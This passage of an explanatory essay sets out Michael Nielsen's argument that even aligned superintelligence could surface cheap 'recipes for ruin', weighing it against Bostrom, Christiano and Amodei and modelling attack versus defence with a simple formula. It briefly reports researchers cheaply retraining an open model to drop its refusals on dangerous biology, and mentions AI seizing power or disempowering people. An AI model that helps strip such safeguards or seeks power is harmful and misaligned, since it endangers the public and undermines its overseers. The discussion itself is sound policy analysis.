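A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates the case for staying in the race. A careful company might think things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does, in which case stopping alone would make matters worse. But every company can make the same calculation about itself, so they may all race even if they agree that a coordinated slowdown would raise the chance to 90%. This is why so many proposals need governments to enforce them.

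### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen thinks people could win this race, align the superintelligence perfectly, and still face disaster. He calls the danger a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill all or nearly all of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence with a deep understanding of chemistry and physics might find one within years, while people alone would take centuries or never find it.

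The idea comes from Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad), but there may also be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought much stronger policing and global governance might prevent the destruction. His hypothesis also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult to develop, so Nielsen's cheap recipe is a more extreme case.

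Nielsen expects people to want AI systems that discover as much as possible, because the knowledge that enables new weapons also brings enormous benefits. A developer can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but other developers, armies and intelligence agencies will set different limits. The limits can also be easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model so that it would help much more with dangerous biology.

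Nielsen thinks alignment is unstable because understanding reality is a clear goal, whereas deciding what a system should refuse to reveal requires agreement among people who want different things. Unless one organisation gains control of everything, there will be several superintelligences with different owners, and at least one may help with almost anything.

Someone would also have to want to cause the disaster. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some members had scientific training, and the cult's leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people but fell far short of their aim. An obedient superintelligence could supply the skill that such groups have usually lacked.

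### Whether alignment research makes this worse

Nielsen also objects that alignment research brings the danger closer. The feedback training that made ChatGPT polite also helped make it one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and its success drew enormous investment into the race for superintelligence. He expects better alignment methods to keep having this effect, because customers and governments prefer systems that behave well.

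Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", since companies will pay for it anyway. The market does much less to supply laws, institutions and public defences against dangerous technology. He compares the problem to fire safety, which requires safer buildings as well as safe matches. He wants people who care about safety to work on governance, defence or a slowdown, preferably outside the AI companies. He admits he knows of no complete plan that would work.

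Nielsen raises a possible exception, which he credits to Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher. If the first superintelligence gained control of everything, its goals would decide the outcome and there would be no rival systems. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of making superintelligence safe, and that companies would still fund plenty of alignment work. He thinks alignment research may have made this scenario less likely while bringing superintelligence closer.

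Nielsen's two claims about alignment research are in tension. If companies would pay someone else to do the work anyway, one more researcher adds little safety but also does little to speed up the race. His claim that the same person could achieve more in a neglected field is more convincing. Some alignment research, such as work on whether a system would seize power if it had a perfect opportunity, may have little commercial value, and his argument gives no reason to neglect it.

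Christiano disagrees with Nielsen about how large the two dangers are. In 2022 he thought AI systems were much more likely to disempower people than people were to destroy themselves with physical technology. If he is right, alignment work deserves a great deal of effort even if it brings superintelligence somewhat closer. Neither of them has measured either risk, so both are relying on experience and judgement.

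### What decides between attack and defence

The most important reply to Nielsen is that aligned AI would help defenders as well. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help counter new biological weapons and prevent wars. If careful developers stay ahead, their systems might discover a dangerous technology first and prepare a defence before anyone else can use it.

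This reply has some historical support. People have fixed the early problems of thousands of inventions, and Nielsen agrees that this approach usually works. People also sometimes act before a disaster. Until recently, some scientists were working towards creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Many of them then published a joint warning that the bacteria might spread unchecked, and publicly abandoned the work. Nielsen worries that superintelligence will produce such discoveries too quickly for people to respond, and that there will be no practical defence against some of them.

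A rough formula shows what each side is assuming:

expected disasters per year = people with access × share who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose a million people have access to a recipe for ruin, one in a million tries to use it each year, and defences stop 99% of attempts. The formula gives 0.01 disasters a year, or about a 63% chance of at least one within a century. If only a thousand people have access, the chance over a century falls to about 0.1%. With a million people, defences would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to match that.

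Restricting access and improving defences can therefore substitute for each other, and alignment can help with both. An aligned system that refuses dangerous requests reduces the number of people with access to dangerous capabilities, as long as they cannot easily get an unrestricted system. Nielsen is pessimistic mainly because he assumes they can. Alignment and security could keep access very limited if powerful systems stay expensive and few organisations run them, but safety will depend almost entirely on defence if anyone can eventually run one at home.

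Defence also has to be affordable and arrive in time. Defenders have to protect everyone against every method of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. But defenders can work openly and use far more money and computing power. Even if an aligned superintelligence could design a defence in an afternoon, people would still have to pay for, manufacture and install it. The slow adoption of secure software suggests that this could take decades, even when everyone already knows about the danger.
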